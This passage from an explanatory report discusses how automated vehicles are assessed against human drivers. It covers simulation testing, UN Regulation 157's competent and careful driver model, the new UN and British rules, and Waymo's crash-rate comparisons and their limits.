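The simulated drivers also have to respond realistically to manoeuvres absent from the recorded traffic, since a new planner will probably do things that human drivers rarely do. Developers can test this on a closed track or in a driving simulator by having the planner merge in front of real people and checking whether the simulated drivers respond to the same merges as those people did. Other parts of the simulation need checking even if the traffic is realistic, because the simulated brakes may work better than real ones, or the simulation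 may give the planner exact positions when its real sensors sometimes miss a motorcycle.

Some simulations start from crashes instead of everyday traffic. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own system in their place. The system avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This method is more informative about emergencies than a similarity score, and it does not require the system to behave like a person. However, the sample contains only crashes that humans had, so it excludes any new kinds of crashes that the system might cause.

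### Standards with a human reference but no duty to imitate

Several standards compare automated vehicles with human drivers but don't require the vehicles to drive like humans. They set a minimum that the vehicles may exceed.

UN Regulation 157 has covered automated lane keeping on motorways since 2021. Its guidance includes a simple model of a competent and careful driver, which helps separate the collisions a system should prevent from those it may be unable to prevent. When another car cuts in, the modelled driver perceives the risk once that car has moved more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 s to evaluate the risk and another 0.75 s to start braking, and reaches a deceleration of 0.774 g (about 7.6 m/s²) after a further 0.6 s.

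Suppose the modelled driver is travelling at 60 km/h, and a car cuts in at 40 km/h. The gap shrinks by 6.4 m before braking starts and by another 3.6 m before the two speeds are equal. The modelled driver therefore avoids a collision if the initial gap is at least 10 m, and the system should too. A system that starts braking after 0.5 s needs an initial gap of only 6.4 m. It easily meets the requirement, although a similarity metric would penalise it for braking 0.65 s earlier than the modelled driver.

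The new UN rules apply the idea to automated driving in general. Connected Automated Driving reports that a system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that manufacturers must submit a safety case, a structured and evidence-backed argument that the vehicle is safe enough, rather than meet a single prescribed performance metric. They must also accept audits of how they manage safety, monitor their vehicles on the road, and report serious events.

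Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes two versions of the rules. One is a binding regulation for countries that apply it, including Japan, South Korea and the EU countries, and they recognise each other's approvals. The other is a template that countries such as the United States and China may choose to turn into national law.

The UN vehicle standards forum adopted both on 24 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The binding version is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave an expected wait of about a month, but the United Nations' formal notice of 30 July (2026) gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027.

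Regulators have not settled how a manufacturer should show that its system is as good as a competent and careful driver. Guidance that Britain proposed in May 2026 would let a manufacturer compare the system with a reference driver, or define the behaviour expected of a competent and careful driver and test for that (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). Under a related proposal, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, no single approach is presumed better, and manufacturers must select and process human driving data appropriately. Assessments of this kind are on the agenda of a working group meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

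Under this guidance, a manufacturer could use recordings of human drivers as part of a safety case, but it would have to explain why those drivers count as competent and careful. A high matching rate with ordinary traffic would not show that they do.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. In June 2025, the government said it planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. In *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) argue that current virtual tests concentrate on avoiding collisions and do not match what regulators need to authorise and monitor vehicles. They propose a framework that evaluates driving both in single scenarios and overall.

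Being "careful" and being "competent" can conflict. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* interprets "careful" as noticing risks in time and "competent" as driving very well, particularly in critical situations. It warns that a model that is too careful would make the vehicle less useful, while a less skilled driver would be a poor reference even if typical. Defining a competent and careful driver therefore partly involves deciding how well people ought to drive, which researchers cannot do simply by averaging recordings.

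When Waymo tests collision avoidance, it compares its system with a reference driver called NIEON, which stands for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". Real people are not always sober and looking at the hazard, so NIEON is a stricter standard than the average driver. Waymo can apply it to individual conflicts but not to crash rates, because nobody records how many miles people drive while unimpaired and attentive.

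### Crash rates on the road

A company whose vehicles have driven enough miles can compare their crashes with those of human drivers directly. Waymo's vehicles drove 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares their crash rates over that distance with human drivers' rates.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
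|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that US law requires it to file, regardless of fault. The human crash rates come from police reports and estimates of distance driven. They include only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Crash rates vary within a city, so Waymo weights the human rates toward the areas where its vehicles drive most.

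Both rates count vehicles involved in crashes, not crashes. If two human-driven cars hit each other after driving 100 miles each, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100. Comparing Waymo's rate with the first figure would make its vehicles look twice as bad as they are.

Some human crashes go unreported to the police. Waymo assumes that this is true of 32% of injury crashes and raises the human rate accordingly. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The overall conclusion does not depend on the adjustment, because the airbag figures show an 82% reduction without it.

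The serious-injury result is based on about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance affects such a small count more, but even the upper end of the 95% interval (about 9 crashes) would mean a reduction of roughly 85%.

None of this requires Waymo's vehicles to drive like people, and the pattern of crashes suggests that they do not. They had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected for human drivers, a reduction of 96%. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 expected, a reduction of only 48%. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of those expected for human drivers.

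That difference bears on whether other drivers can predict the vehicles. Rear-end crashes would be expected if people behind a robotaxi were surprised when it braked. In most of Waymo's recent serious crashes, too, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, as an earlier section noted. But the rate is still about half the human one, and a vehicle that rarely causes crashes will mostly be in crashes that others cause. The figures don't show how many of the remaining crashes more human-like braking would prevent.

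The comparison has several limits:

- **Roads and weather.** It leaves out freeways, so it provides no evidence about high-speed merges like the one used as an example throughout. The cities have little snow, and Waymo does not adjust for time of day. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also point to the vehicles' restriction to urban roads that have been mapped in advance.
- **Drivers and cars.** The human rates include impaired drivers and older cars. In a study of insurance claims with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than people driving recent models, so newer cars explain little of the difference. No similar comparison exists for sober, attentive drivers.
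- **Deaths.** Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful result.
- **Software.** The figures combine many versions of the system. A recent version could be better or worse than the total suggests.

Waymo did the analysis itself, although it publishes the data so that others can repeat it. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller difference. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the institute examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers. Austin was the exception, with a higher rate for Waymo than for human drivers. In Waymo's newer data, its injury crash rate in Austin is 84% below the human rate. The two Austin results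 cover different periods and kinds of crashes, so they do not necessarily conflict.

Crash rates also become available too late to use in deciding whether a new system should go on the road. Detecting a 20% reduction in injury crashes with 80% probability would take about 49 million miles of driving, even if the human rate were known exactly. Waymo uses tests and a safety case to decide whether new software is safe enough to release, and uses its crash record afterward to check whether that process worked.
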